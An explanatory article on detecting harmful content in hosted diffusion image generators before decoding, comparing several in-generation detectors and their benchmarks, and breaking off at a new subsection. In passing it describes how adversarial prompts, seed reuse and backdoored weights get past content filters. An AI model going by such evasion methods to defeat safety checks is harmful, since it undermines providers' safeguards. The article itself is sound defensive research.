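# Detecting adversarially steered outputs in hosted diffusion image and video services before decoding

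## How a hosted generator makes an image, and where it can be steered and inspected

Diffusion models are neural networks that make images or video by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model, works this way, as do many of the image generators that companies run as online services. In a hosted service, the user sends a request, and the company runs the model on its own machines and returns only the finished picture. The company can read every intermediate stage and stop the run at any point.

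Some users try to get violent, sexual or illegal pictures out of a service that forbids them, and a model can also have unwanted behaviour already trained into it. A steered output is a sample that a user or a tampered model has pushed towards content the provider wants to prevent. In-generation detection checks for such outputs while the picture is still forming.

### One request from start to finish

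*Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (Liu, Zhang and Long, 2026) divides a Stable Diffusion request into four stages. First, a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors. Second, the service draws an array of random numbers, which looks like television static. Third, the model removes noise from that array over a series of denoising steps, typically 50. Fourth, a decoder turns the cleaned array into a picture. The steps are numbered from the noisiest, so step 5 of 50 is early.

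The array is called a latent, and it is much smaller than the picture. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues proposed this design in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) because most of the bits in a digital image hold detail nobody perceives, and running diffusion on all of them wastes computation. They first trained an autoencoder, in which an encoder network compresses a picture and a decoder network rebuilds it, and then ran diffusion only on the compressed version. The encoder shrinks each side of the picture by a factor f, for which they tried values from 1 to 32. At f = 8, a picture of 512 × 512 pixels becomes a 64 × 64 grid. With four numbers in each cell, the latent holds 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 colour values in the picture. The decoder runs only once, at the end. The sequence of latents before that, from pure noise to the finished sample,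 is called a trajectory.

The prompt enters at every step through cross-attention. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a 2026 textbook, describes this as a lookup in which each location in the developing image has a query, the encoded words supply the keys and values, and the location draws most on the words whose keys best match its query. The match scores form a rough map of where each word is influencing the image, and a provider can record them along with the latents.

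### The noising equation and the predicted clean latent

To train the model, developers take the latent of a real picture, $z_0$, and mix it with random Gaussian noise, $\epsilon$. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWGUARD*, write the mixture as

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The cumulative noise factor $\bar\alpha_t$ sets the proportions of clean latent and noise in the mixture. The latent is almost clean when $\bar\alpha_t$ is near 1 and almost pure noise when it is near 0. The subscript t increases with the amount of noise, so it is largest at step 1 and falls with each later step.

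The network receives $z_t$, t and the encoded prompt, and learns to estimate $\epsilon$. Its estimate, $\hat\epsilon$, is the predicted noise. Once the provider has that, it can solve the equation for the clean latent:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

This is the predicted clean latent, the model's current estimate of the final latent. The formula appears in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (Song, Meng and Ermon, 2020), which uses plain $\alpha_t$ for the quantity that most later papers write as $\bar\alpha_t$. The difference matters when copying a formula from one paper into code written for another.

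Suppose a latent holds a single number, with a clean value of 2, noise of −1 and $\bar\alpha_t$ of 0.36, so that the two square roots are 0.6 and 0.8. The noisy value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.4. A network that estimates the noise perfectly recovers (0.4 + 0.8) / 0.6 = 2. If it estimates −0.7 instead, it gets (0.4 + 0.56) / 0.6 = 1.6, so an error of 0.3 in the noise becomes an error of 0.4 in the clean latent. The multiplier is $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, here 1.33. Near the start of a run, when $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.01, the multiplier is about 10, and the same noise error shifts the estimate by 3. Early predicted clean latents are therefore rough guesses, and a check that uses them has to allow for large errors.

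A denoising step then uses both estimates. In the version by Song and colleagues,

$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\hat\epsilon + \sigma_t \cdot (\text{fresh noise})$$

The sampler estimates the finished latent, mixes the predicted noise back in at a lower level, and repeats. If the next level in the example is $\bar\alpha$ = 0.64 and $\sigma_t$ is zero, the new value is 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.6 × (−0.7) = 0.86.

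Setting $\sigma_t$ to zero at every step removes the fresh noise and makes the process deterministic. The starting latent alone then determines the final image (*Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, 2026), provided that the model, prompt and settings stay the same. A provider can therefore replay a suspicious request from its stored seed, the number that generates the starting latent, and inspect the same trajectory. A user who has found a seed that yields a forbidden picture can also reuse it.

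### Guidance, and the newer flow models

Stable Diffusion does not use the raw prediction. At each step the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \hat\epsilon_{\text{empty}} + \gamma\,(\hat\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \hat\epsilon_{\text{empty}})$$

This is classifier-free guidance, after the 2022 paper *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. Developers randomly drop the text during training so that one network learns to predict both with and without it. The guidance scale $\gamma$ sets how strongly the prompt influences the image. Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, give the usual range as above 0 and up to 20. If the network predicts 0.2 for a cell without the text and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7 produces 0.9, well above both. Users can often also supply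 a negative prompt, which replaces the empty text and steers the image away from whatever it describes.

An engineer might reasonably use "the predicted noise" for any of three quantities at each step: the prediction with the prompt, the prediction without it, and the guided combination of the two. A detector trained on one of them should not receive another in production.

Recent generators mostly use a variant called rectified flow, according to *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026). The path between picture and noise is a straight line, $z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon$, and the network learns the velocity along it, $v = \epsilon - z_0$. The sampler uses the learned velocity to move in small steps from noise at $t=1$ to a picture at $t=0$. The same two signals can still be computed from the predicted velocity, as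 $\hat z_0 = z_t - t\,\hat v$ and $\hat\epsilon = z_t + (1-t)\,\hat v$. *FluxSpace* (2024) likewise treats a velocity network as a noise predictor after a change of variables, and the monograph *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the older and newer formulations from one shared velocity field. A provider can therefore compute the inputs to a noise-based detector on a flow model. A classifier trained on the old model may well not work on those inputs, so it would need to be tested.

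### Who controls what

Users steer a hosted generator mainly through the prompt. *Seeing It Before It Happens* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes naive prompts, which describe the forbidden content openly, from adversarial prompts, which look harmless to a filter but still produce that content. Some published methods find adversarial prompts without any knowledge of the model's internals, by submitting text and examining the output, which any paying customer can do.

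Depending on the service, the user may control more than the text:

- The seed. A user who can set it can try many and keep the one that misbehaves. A user who cannot set it can press the button again.
- An input image. In image-to-image generation the service encodes the user's picture, adds some noise and starts denoising from there. The upload can carry content that the prompt never mentions, and the run begins partway along the usual trajectory, so the early steps may not exist.
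- Add-on weights. These are small files that adjust the network towards a style or a subject. They change the model itself, and with it the predicted noise for every prompt.

The provider sees all of this, plus every latent, prediction and attention score. It also decides whether a check runs at all. Stable Diffusion ships with a safety checker that withholds unsuitable finished images, but Schramowski and colleagues found that Lexica, a public website offering the model, would generate images that the checker was known to withhold, apparently without restriction. A hosted service can keep users from disabling the check, but a provider can't stop someone who runs open weights at home from deleting it.

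Steering is harder to detect when the model itself has been tampered with. A provider that downloads or buys weights relies on whoever trained them, and that party may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger in the input sets off. The provider can still see every internal value, but the tampered model produces those values. If the behaviour stays dormant until the trigger arrives, ordinary traffic shows what normal sampling looks like, and a triggered request might stand out against it. Tampering that acts on every request is harder to detect because it is part of the baseline from the first day. The provider would need a trusted copy for comparison, since comparing the model with its own past will never reveal the tampering.

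### Three places to put a check

Checking the prompt takes the least computation, because a blocked request needs no denoising. *Latent Guard*, by Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, reports that, from what was publicly known in 2024, Midjourney and Leonardo.ai appeared to use lists of banned words, while DALL-E 3 combined such lists with a language model that processes the prompt and a classifier on the output. The paper cautions that companies disclose little.

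A text filter can fail even when nobody words the prompt to evade it, because the text alone does not determine the image. For the Wukong paper, Liu and colleagues generated ten images from each prompt in I2P, a standard test set, changing only the seed. About 83% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image, but only 32% of all the images were unsafe. Those prompts therefore produced unsafe images on roughly four seeds in ten, on average. Whether such a prompt gives an unsafe image depends on the seed, so even a perfect text filter would have to block some safe images or let some unsafe ones through. A text filter also does not check uploaded images or add-on weights.

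At the other end, a check on the finished image examines what the viewer will see. It can detect visible content whether the prompt, the seed or a tampered model produced it, and ordinary image classifiers suit the job. However, the provider must spend the compute for a complete run before it learns anything, and the user waits longer. The finished image also holds only weak evidence, if any, of how it was made, so an abnormal run that produces an ordinary landscape will pass.

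A service can also check the unfinished latent, after the input has been submitted but before the image is decoded. By then the prompt, the seed, any upload and any change to the weights have all affected the latent, so the check can use their combined effect. It can also use how the latent changed from step to step. Stopping generation at step 5 of 50 saves the other 45 steps and the decoding.

A check during generation can miss small details that have not formed yet, such as a hand gesture or a badge, and these can decide whether a picture breaks the rules. Noise also makes detection harder. In the FLOWGUARD experiments, Yang and colleagues found that conventional classifiers performed close to random guessing on noisy intermediate images. They also point out that latents differ between models in shape and statistics, so a detector built directly on one model's latents does not fit another's.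 Neither this check nor one on the finished image can establish whether the person shown exists and agreed to be shown. A provider can combine the three checks, and it makes sense to run the prompt check before either of the others because it takes little compute.

### Two different questions

An alarm during generation could be a prediction that the sample, if finished, will show forbidden content, or a report that the sampling is abnormal. Conflating the two causes much confusion. Abnormal here means out-of-distribution, with latents or step-to-step changes that differ from those of ordinary requests.

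Schramowski and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion a real user's prompt for a painting of the four horsewomen of the apocalypse, and it produced inappropriate images 80% of the time. This did not require an attack. The model was unmodified, the prompt and seed were ordinary, and the images reflected what the model had learned from its training data. A content detector should fire on most of those runs, but there is no particular reason to expect an abnormality detector to do so.

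Sampling can be abnormal even when the content is fine. Suppose a user loads add-on weights trained on a friend's watercolours and asks for a lighthouse. The weights change the network, and its latents may drift well away from the provider's baseline, but the result is simply a watercolour of a lighthouse. A backdoor that inserts a company's logo into landscapes would be another such case, though the provider would want to know about it.

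Abnormal sampling and forbidden content can occur together, since an attacker who steers a model strongly may disturb the sampling while producing a forbidden picture. But one is not evidence of the other unless a test shows a link. A detector that predicts nudity very accurately might still miss every logo backdoor. Abnormal sampling is also not necessarily malicious, as the lighthouse example shows.

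### How researchers score a detector

Most detectors output a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold chosen by the provider. The detection rate (also called the true positive rate or recall) is the share of harmful or manipulated requests that raise an alarm. The false alarm rate (or false positive rate) is the share of harmless requests that do. If 950 of 1,000 harmful requests and 200 of 10,000 harmless ones raise an alarm, the detection rate is 95% and the false alarm rate is 2%. Some papers instead report precision, the share of alarms that are correct, which here is 950 of 1,150, or 83%. Unlike the two rates, precision changes with the mix of harmful and harmless requests. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, so it has the same problem.

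Moving the threshold improves one rate but worsens the other. AUROC does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one. Suppose three harmful requests score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The harmful request scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A detector that assigned scores at random would average 0.5.

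A provider has to run its detector at a single threshold, so many papers report the false alarm rate at 95% detection, often written FPR@TPR95, as well as an average over thresholds. The tester lowers the threshold until 95% of the harmful cases raise an alarm, then measures what fraction of the harmless cases also do.

These measures can give very different results for the same tool. In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation service on prompts. Its average AUROC was 0.91, but its accuracy was only 62% on test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, where random guessing would score 50%. The service ranked prompts well, but its decision threshold was poorly suited to these prompts. To catch 95% of the harmful prompts, it would have had to flag about 40% of the harmless ones, which is the closest of the three figures to what a provider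 needs to know.

### The usual test material

Harmful examples come mostly from I2P (inappropriate image prompts), which the seed experiment above also drew on. Schramowski and colleagues built it by searching Lexica, which stores prompts that real users have written for Stable Diffusion, with 26 keywords and phrases and collecting the prompts behind the top 250 images for each. After they removed duplicates, 4,703 prompts remained in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. Later papers sometimes wrongly describe these prompts as hand-crafted attacks. An automatic toxicity scorer flagged only 1.5% of the prompts, but automatic image classifiers flagged 39% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from them as inappropriate. These classifiers err on the side of flagging an image, and Schramowski and colleagues estimate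 that they wrongly flag roughly 9% of images.

Harmless examples usually come from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a large public collection of everyday photographs, each with five human-written captions. Its 2014 training and validation sets together hold 123,287 images. Researchers use a caption as a prompt and label the result safe. COCO captions differ from Lexica prompts in style as well as subject, which is one reason to be cautious about scores on this pairing. Neither collection involves a tampered model or an altered sampler, so a score on I2P against COCO measures content forecasting and not the detection of abnormal generation.

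## Reading the model's own signals in the first steps

A diffusion model already predicts the noise in its latent at every step, so a provider can classify that prediction, or the values inside the network that lead up to it, without decoding an image. In-Generation Detection (IGD), which Yang and colleagues proposed in *Seeing It Before It Happens*, treats the predicted noise as a vector and trains a small network on it. Wukong, from Liu and colleagues, works further inside the generator and reuses its attention weights to check the latent for seven kinds of harm. Both methods predict what the output will show, and neither paper tests for abnormal sampling.

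### Classifying the predicted noise

The network estimates the noise using the encoded prompt as an input, and for a given latent and step, the predicted noise and the predicted clean latent determine each other. The noise estimate therefore contains information about the predicted picture, including any nudity, though mixed with the random starting values. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an earlier observation that the predicted noise maps roughly linearly to the finished image. If that holds, even a simple classifier may be able to detect nudity from the noise estimate.

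Yang and colleagues first checked by eye whether predicted noise differs by subject. They took 50 prompts for each of six subjects (bicycles, boats, trains, blood, nudity and shootings), recorded the noise Stable Diffusion 1.5 predicted at a random step, and plotted it with t-SNE, a method that turns long lists of numbers into points on a flat map while keeping similar items close. Prompts on the same subject clustered together, and the harmful subjects lay mostly apart from the harmless ones. A t-SNE map can make groups look more separate than they are, so a classifier's score on new prompts is better evidence.

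IGD runs Stable Diffusion 1.5 for the first five of its 50 steps, then flattens the predicted noise into a vector and passes it through five fully connected layers. If the output is "harmful", generation stops. The paper's formula refers to the noise predicted with the prompt, before guidance amplifies it, so an engineer copying the method should use that prediction.

The training set holds 1,400 I2P prompts, 200 from each category, and 1,400 COCO captions, which is small for an input of this size. The predicted noise has the same shape as the latent, 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, or nearly six for every training example. With more inputs than examples, a single linear layer can almost always fit the training set perfectly, even if the labels are random. A first hidden layer of 512 units, a common width, would add 8.4 million weights. High training accuracy therefore doesn't show that the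 network has learned to detect steered outputs, and it has to be tested on prompts it has not seen.

For that test, Yang and colleagues used 647 further I2P prompts, with their original wording, and 647 COCO captions. IGD classified 90.96% correctly, with an AUROC of 95.48%. When set to catch 95% of the harmful prompts, it also flagged 26.12% of the harmless ones, or about 169 of the 647. At the same detection rate, the best of the seven text-based tools, OpenAI's moderation service, flagged 44.51%. IGD is clearly better, but few providers could accept refusing a quarter of ordinary requests. With a separate threshold for each category, the false alarm rate ranged from 29% for self-harm to zero for hate, though there were only 47 hate prompts.

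IGD still reached an AUROC of 94.78% on 500 prompts from the web forum 4chan, chosen for high toxicity and for syntax that resembles COCO captions. It therefore probably does not depend only on the difference in phrasing between Lexica's users and people who write photo captions. Text filters did far better on the same prompts. At 95% detection, IGD raised false alarms on 28% of harmless prompts, OpenAI's service on 0.6%, and Detoxify, an open toxicity classifier, on none. On 404 prompts from Lexica, IGD did better than OpenAI's service, with false alarms on 10% of harmless prompts compared with 75%. Text filters are the better tool for openly toxic wording, and IGD is useful when the wording is less explicit.

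IGD was much worse at distinguishing one harm from another. When Yang and colleagues trained it to classify prompts as "clean" or as one of the seven harmful categories, it classified 93.98% of the clean prompts correctly, but no more than 67.16% of the prompts in any harmful category. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

The experiment on network depth shows the risk of choosing a detector by its accuracy. A three-layer version had an accuracy of 50.15%, about the same as chance, but its AUROC was 96.47% and its false-alarm rate was 16.07% at 95% detection, both better than the five-layer version's. Its default threshold was probably badly placed, as with OpenAI's moderation service. Yang and colleagues chose five layers because of the accuracy figure, but a provider that sets its own threshold would have done better with three. The ten-layer version had a lower AUROC and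 a false-alarm rate of 45.90%, as one might expect with so few examples.

### Searching the latent with the generator's attention

To motivate Wukong, Liu and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "A girl is covered with blood in the bathroom" for the first denoising step, then replaced it with "A dog is on the grass" for the remaining steps. The finished picture still contained blood, although a latent after one step looks like static to a person. This is a reason to look for harmful content early, but the demonstration is one pair of prompts in one figure, with no count of how often early content persists, so it doesn't settle which step to use.

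Liu and colleagues also looked at the match scores in the generator's cross-attention layers. For the word "car", the scores were high where the car would appear, even in early steps. The same thing happened with a word that was not in the prompt. When the model was drawing "a naked woman", the scores for "sexual" were highest in the region that held the woman. A provider can therefore choose its own words and look for them in any user's latent.

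The generator takes its queries from the latent and its keys and values from the prompt:

$$Q_C = W_{Q_C}\,\varphi,\qquad K_C = W_{K_C}\,\tau,\qquad V_C = W_{V_C}\,\tau$$

Here $\varphi$ is the network's internal representation of the latent, $\tau$ is the encoded prompt, and each $W$ is a matrix of weights learned when the generator was trained. Wukong reverses the roles. Its queries are seven harm words, and the locations supply the keys and values:

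$$Q = W_{K_C}\,E,\qquad K = W_{Q_C}\,\varphi,\qquad V = W_V\,\varphi,\qquad F = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

$E$ holds the encodings of the seven words, from the same text encoder that processes prompts. Each category has to fit in one word, so "illegal activity" becomes "Illegal" and "self-harm" becomes "Wound". Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query, keeps the scores in a workable range.

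Wukong multiplies words and locations by the same two matrices as the generator, so a match score means the same thing in both. They differ in how the softmax turns these scores into positive weights. The generator's weights add up to one across the words at each location, while Wukong's add up to one across the locations for each harm word. The layer that Liu and colleagues plot for Stable Diffusion XL has 4,096 locations.

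Suppose there were only three locations, and "violence" had scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0. The softmax weights would be about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the values at those locations were 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the result would be 0.74, compared with 0.4 for a plain average. A small bloody patch that a plain average would dilute can thus dominate the result for "violence". The weights add up to one even if nothing in the picture matches, so a quiet landscape also produces a result for "violence", and later layers have to classify it as harmless.

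With the default settings, the generator runs nine complete steps. In the tenth, it runs as far as the last cross-attention layer and passes $\varphi$ to Wukong. The attention formula produces seven rows of features, one per harm word. A feed-forward network and a prediction layer convert each row into a probability that the finished image will show that harm. If any probability exceeds 0.5, the run stops. Otherwise, the generator completes step 10 and continues.

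The generator, the encoded harm words and the two borrowed matrices stay frozen, while the feed-forward and prediction layers are trained. The paper is inconsistent about $W_V$. The method description calls it a new trainable matrix, but a later passage lists only the feed-forward and prediction layers as trainable and says $F$ can be computed once in advance, which works only if $W_V$ is fixed. Anyone rebuilding Wukong should check the released code to see whether $W_V$ is trained.

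### Labels for images instead of prompts

IGD's labels come from the source of the prompt, so a prompt in I2P counts as harmful even when the resulting image is innocent. Liu and colleagues built a dataset, Wukong-Demons, that labels each image separately. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that handles text and images, list about 50 concepts for each of the seven harm categories and write 20 prompts per concept. They then ran each of the 7,640 prompts through Stable Diffusion XL ten times, recording the seeds, to make 76,400 images. GPT-4o-mini labelled every image for each category. Where OpenAI's moderation model gave a different result, they had GPT-4o-mini review its label, and people checked roughly a tenth of the images. About 54% of the images received at least one harm label.

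These labels let the detector learn how the outcome varies with the seed. For example, one prompt in the dataset describes a woman tracing her fingers along bare flesh. With seed 0 it produced an artistic close-up of hands, and with seed 1 it produced an image that the labelling model marked as sexual.

Liu and colleagues trained Wukong on 70% of the dataset plus an equal number of COCO prompts. On the held-out part, its AUROC was 0.955, compared with 0.783 for OpenAI's moderation service, again the best text-based tool. On I2P, Wukong scored 0.877 and the moderation service 0.818. On CoPro, a collection of machine-written prompts that pairs each unsafe prompt with a safe version replacing the offending terms, they scored 0.936 and 0.838. The gap is widest on Wukong's own dataset, but Wukong had trained on similar prompts and the moderation service had not, so I2P and CoPro are fairer comparisons.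 CoPro is the more persuasive of the two because its safe prompts closely resemble its unsafe ones. Wukong's lower score on I2P could be because those prompts come from real users and may differ more from GPT-4o-mini's than CoPro's do.

Liu and colleagues also claim in the abstract that accuracy is comparable to that of filters on finished images. They chose not to include an image filter in the comparison, so the experiments don't directly support this claim.

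Liu and colleagues removed parts of Wukong to see what each contributes. On the Wukong-Demons test set, replacing the attention with a plain average lowered the AUROC from 0.955 to 0.865, and training with one safe-or-unsafe label in place of seven lowered it to 0.893. Removing the feed-forward network hurt most, lowering it to 0.781, about the level of the moderation service. The order was the same on I2P and CoPro. They didn't try the same attention layer with freshly trained matrices in place of the ones borrowed from the generator, so the ablations show that attention helps, but not that it helps because of the generator's weights.

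### Moving to diffusion transformers

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL use a U-Net, a neural network that shrinks its internal grid in stages and then enlarges it again. Their U-Nets take in the prompt through separate cross-attention layers, which Wukong depends on. Liu and colleagues limit their claims to U-Nets and leave diffusion transformers, which many newer generators use, to future work.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Concepts Lie Within?*, explain why the move is awkward. A diffusion transformer splits the latent into tokens, joins them to the prompt tokens, and processes the whole sequence with joint attention, so it has no separate cross-attention layer. In FLUX, an openly released transformer, a 512 × 512 picture gives 1,024 image tokens and the prompt adds 512, so each attention map has 1,536 rows and columns. The 1,024 × 512 block of scores between image tokens and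 prompt tokens plays the role of cross-attention, but the softmax normalizes those scores together with the scores among image tokens.

Zhang and colleagues use that block to measure how strongly the image tokens attend to each word of the prompt in every attention head (each layer runs several attention calculations, or heads, side by side). These measurements form a signature for each word, which they compare with stored signatures of risky and safe concepts. They then weaken the attention to risky words and let the run continue. On FLUX, this cut the share of sexual images on their test prompts from 100% to 45.9%. This figure measures suppression, so it is not comparable with a detection rate, but it suggests that joint attention contains usable signals about content. The signatures cover only words in the prompt, whereas Wukong can search for words the user never typed.

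IGD needs nothing from inside the network, so in principle it also works on models that predict velocity, once the provider converts velocity to predicted noise. A 16-channel latent for a 1,024 × 1,024 image holds 16 × 128 × 128 = 262,144 numbers, sixteen times as many as IGD's original input. This is a problem because the number of training prompts does not grow to match.

*When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer detector, Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception (CSTI), which avoids the problem by summarising activations before classifying them. It works on both kinds of network. Classifier-free guidance already runs the network with and without the prompt at each step. CSTI subtracts one run's activations at a single middle layer from the other's, which leaves the prompt's effect on that layer. For each channel, it keeps the mean difference over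 all locations and the root mean square, which measures the size of the differences regardless of sign. If a channel differs by +2 in half the picture and −2 in the other half, the mean is 0 and the root mean square is 2, so the mean alone would miss the effect. At a 5% false alarm rate, CSTI detected 94.5% of harmful prompts with both numbers, 85.9% with means alone and 82.6% with root mean squares alone, averaged over all its test collections, including adversarial ones.

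CSTI collects these summaries at steps 5, 10 and 15, compresses them to 128 numbers and fits a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum with a cut-off. It trains on only 400 examples for each generator and harm, but that is about three per classifier input, compared with about one for every six inputs in IGD. Logistic regression also beat three more flexible classifiers on average, including a neural network. The choice of layer mattered more than the choice of classifier. For violence on Z-Image, a recent transformer, the detection rate rose from 42% at the first layer to 95.5% at layer 14.

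Li and colleagues also retested IGD and Wukong, adapting them where the architecture required it. The table gives the share of I2P prompts that each detector caught when it flagged 5% of harmless prompts, first for nudity and then for violence.

| Generator | Network | IGD | Wukong | CSTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | U-Net | 96.8% / 77.3% | 86.7% / 76.8% | 98.5% / 83.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | U-Net | 95.5% / 72.9% | 90.1% / 84.3% | 99.3% / 84.7% |
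| Stable Diffusion XL | U-Net | 89.4% / 76.8% | 93.0% / 74.9% | 100% / 84.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | transformer | 84.1% / 71.8% | 82.7% / 75.7% | 95.1% / 85.7% |
| Z-Image | transformer | 92.3% / 82.9% | 79.2% / 71.0% | 96.3% / 91.7% |

The two older detectors, Wukong and IGD, don't score drastically worse on transformers than on U-Nets. Wukong's nudity scores are lower on transformers than on any of the U-Nets, while IGD's results are mixed, and its best violence score is on a transformer, Z-Image. CSTI scores highest in every comparison, but its developers also ran the test. All the detectors score lower on violence than on nudity, perhaps because violence takes more varied visual forms.

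The absolute figures are less reliable than the comparison. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, IGD caught 95.5% of I2P's nudity prompts at a 5% false-alarm rate in this test. In its own paper, it caught 95% of I2P's sexual prompts on the same generator, but at a 26% false-alarm rate. The two tests used different harmless prompts and probably different training data. A provider can't use either result to predict its own error rates.

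CSTI needs a run with the prompt and a run without it. Some fast generators skip classifier-free guidance to save time, so on those generators the provider would have to run the network a second time at each checked step. Each combination of generator and harm also needs its own fitted detector, so the table's five generators and two harms required ten detectors.

A classifier can also use the predicted clean latent without decoding it. In *InGuard*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this on five recent open-weight generators, including Z-Image-Turbo, Qwen-Image and a version of FLUX.2. They replace the first layer of a standard image classifier of 88.6 million weights so that it accepts latent channels instead of red, green and blue. Before any safety training, they encode ordinary photographs into latents and train the classifier to reproduce the features that an unmodified copy computes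 from the photographs. This takes little compute because encoding a photograph requires one pass and no denoising. They then train the classifier on labelled latents from real runs to detect pornography, gore and five cartoon characters that the test policy restricts.

The pretraining helps most when labelled runs are scarce. On Z-Image-Turbo with 5,000 training examples, it raised the average F1 score by 3.55 points to 90.18%. This was close to the classifier's score with 20,000 examples and no pretraining. With 50,000 examples, the gain was 0.82 points. Wang and colleagues also compare their detector with a classifier on the finished image, which Liu and colleagues do not. Halfway through a run or slightly earlier, the latent detector's average F1 was 0.26 to 1.71 points lower than the image classifier's, depending on the generator.

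### Which step to read

A provider that checks too early may find little to detect, and one that waits spends compute on pictures it will discard. One might expect accuracy to rise steadily as the picture forms. For IGD it does not, as the results on unaltered I2P prompts from Yang and colleagues show:

| Step of 50 | Accuracy | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.96% | 95.48% | 26.12% |
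| 10 | 84.47% | 92.05% | 35.09% |
| 15 | 80.76% | 88.28% | 53.63% |
| 20 | 83.62% | 91.21% | 42.35% |
| 30 | 85.01% | 92.96% | 35.70% |
| 40 | 88.18% | 95.33% | 26.43% |
| 50 | 90.26% | 96.16% | 20.56% |

The choice of test prompts can't explain a ten-point fall, because chance variation on about 1,300 prompts is around one point. A badly placed cut-off doesn't explain it either, because AUROC also falls and doesn't depend on a cut-off. But Yang and colleagues report only one result per step, and it is unknown how much the results would vary if the network were retrained.

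The other detectors improve over the same early steps. Wukong's AUROC is already above 0.7 at step 1 on all three of its test sets and rises to a peak within the first ten steps. CSTI detects 88.4% of nudity prompts and 85.2% of violence prompts at a 5% false alarm rate when it reads only step 5. When it reads only step 15, it detects 92.2% on average. Wang and colleagues also found a usable signal at the first step and generally better results over the next few. The dip at step 15 therefore seems to come from IGD or its test rather than from diffusion in general.

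Nobody has tested why. What follows is conjecture.

One possible explanation is that Yang and colleagues used the same seed, and so the same starting noise, for every prompt. The latents would then be identical at step 1, and any difference in predicted noise would come from the prompt alone. The trajectories would still be close together at step 5, but by step 15 they would have drifted apart in ways that depend on many details of each picture, and a classifier with 2,800 examples would struggle to separate harm from everything else. The paper's description of its settings doesn't mention seeds. Anyone adopting IGD should train and test it with a fresh seed for every request, because hosted services normally run that way.

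Differences in the labels could also explain these results. IGD learns to recognise which collection a prompt came from, and the predicted noise may depend mostly on the prompt early on and on the particular picture later. The recovery near step 50 could then come from surface texture, which forms late and may differ between the collections, since many Lexica prompts ask for digital paintings and COCO captions describe photographs. Wukong's labels depend on the image, so waiting for the image to form should help it. However, CSTI also learns from the type of prompt and still improves between steps 5 and 15, which is evidence against this explanation.

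The signal itself could also be the cause. Wukong and CSTI use activations from inside the network. Information about objects is probably easier to extract from these than from the output, which has to match the noise at every location. This would explain why IGD behaves differently, but not why it recovers.

Reading several steps together helps some detectors more than others. For CSTI, combining steps 5, 10 and 15 raised the average detection rate from 92.2% to 94.5%. When Li and colleagues set every threshold by the same routine on separate harmless prompts, the combined version raised false alarms on 4.2% of new harmless prompts, compared with 15.9%, 13.5% and 10.4% for the versions that read only step 5, 10 or 15. Joining steps 5, 15 and 25 helped IGD little, lowering its false alarm rate at 95% detection from 26.1% to 24.1%. This may be because joining them triples IGD's input to 49,152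 numbers without adding examples. With all the steps joined, IGD's AUROC reached 99.80%, but by then it is too late to stop the generation.

Step numbers also don't transfer between generators. Step 5 of 50 is a tenth of the way through a run, but Z-Image-Turbo takes only nine steps, so that point falls within its first step. Wang and colleagues check that model after its fourth step, the three ten-step models after their fifth, and a twenty-step model after its ninth, which is 44% to 50% of the way through each run. A provider that moves to a faster generator has to measure the curve again, and stopping a flagged run will save fewer steps.

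All of these curves come from requests that start from text. *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) traces how unsafe content enters the picture through joint attention. For text, it finds that harmful meaning enters during the first few steps, which agrees with the prompt-swap demonstration. When a user uploads a picture to edit, harmful visual content keeps entering from the upload through most of the run, and the written instruction matters less. In an editing service, a single check at step 5 could come before much of the harmful content has arrived. None of the detectors here has published results for editing, so a provider that offers it would have to measure separately which step works best and may need to check more than once.

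## Making a cheap preview of an unfinished image

A provider has to refit a detector such as CSTI for every generator, which is a lot of work for a company that often replaces its models. A rough picture is a more portable input. Stable Diffusion XL's latents have four channels and Stable Diffusion 3's have 16, but both generators produce pictures in red, green and blue. If each generator has its own small decoder, the provider can train a single image classifier and use it for all of them. FlowGuard, which Yang and colleagues at Fudan University published in April 2026, works this way. (They are not the Yang and colleagues who built IGD.)

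### A decoder with twelve numbers

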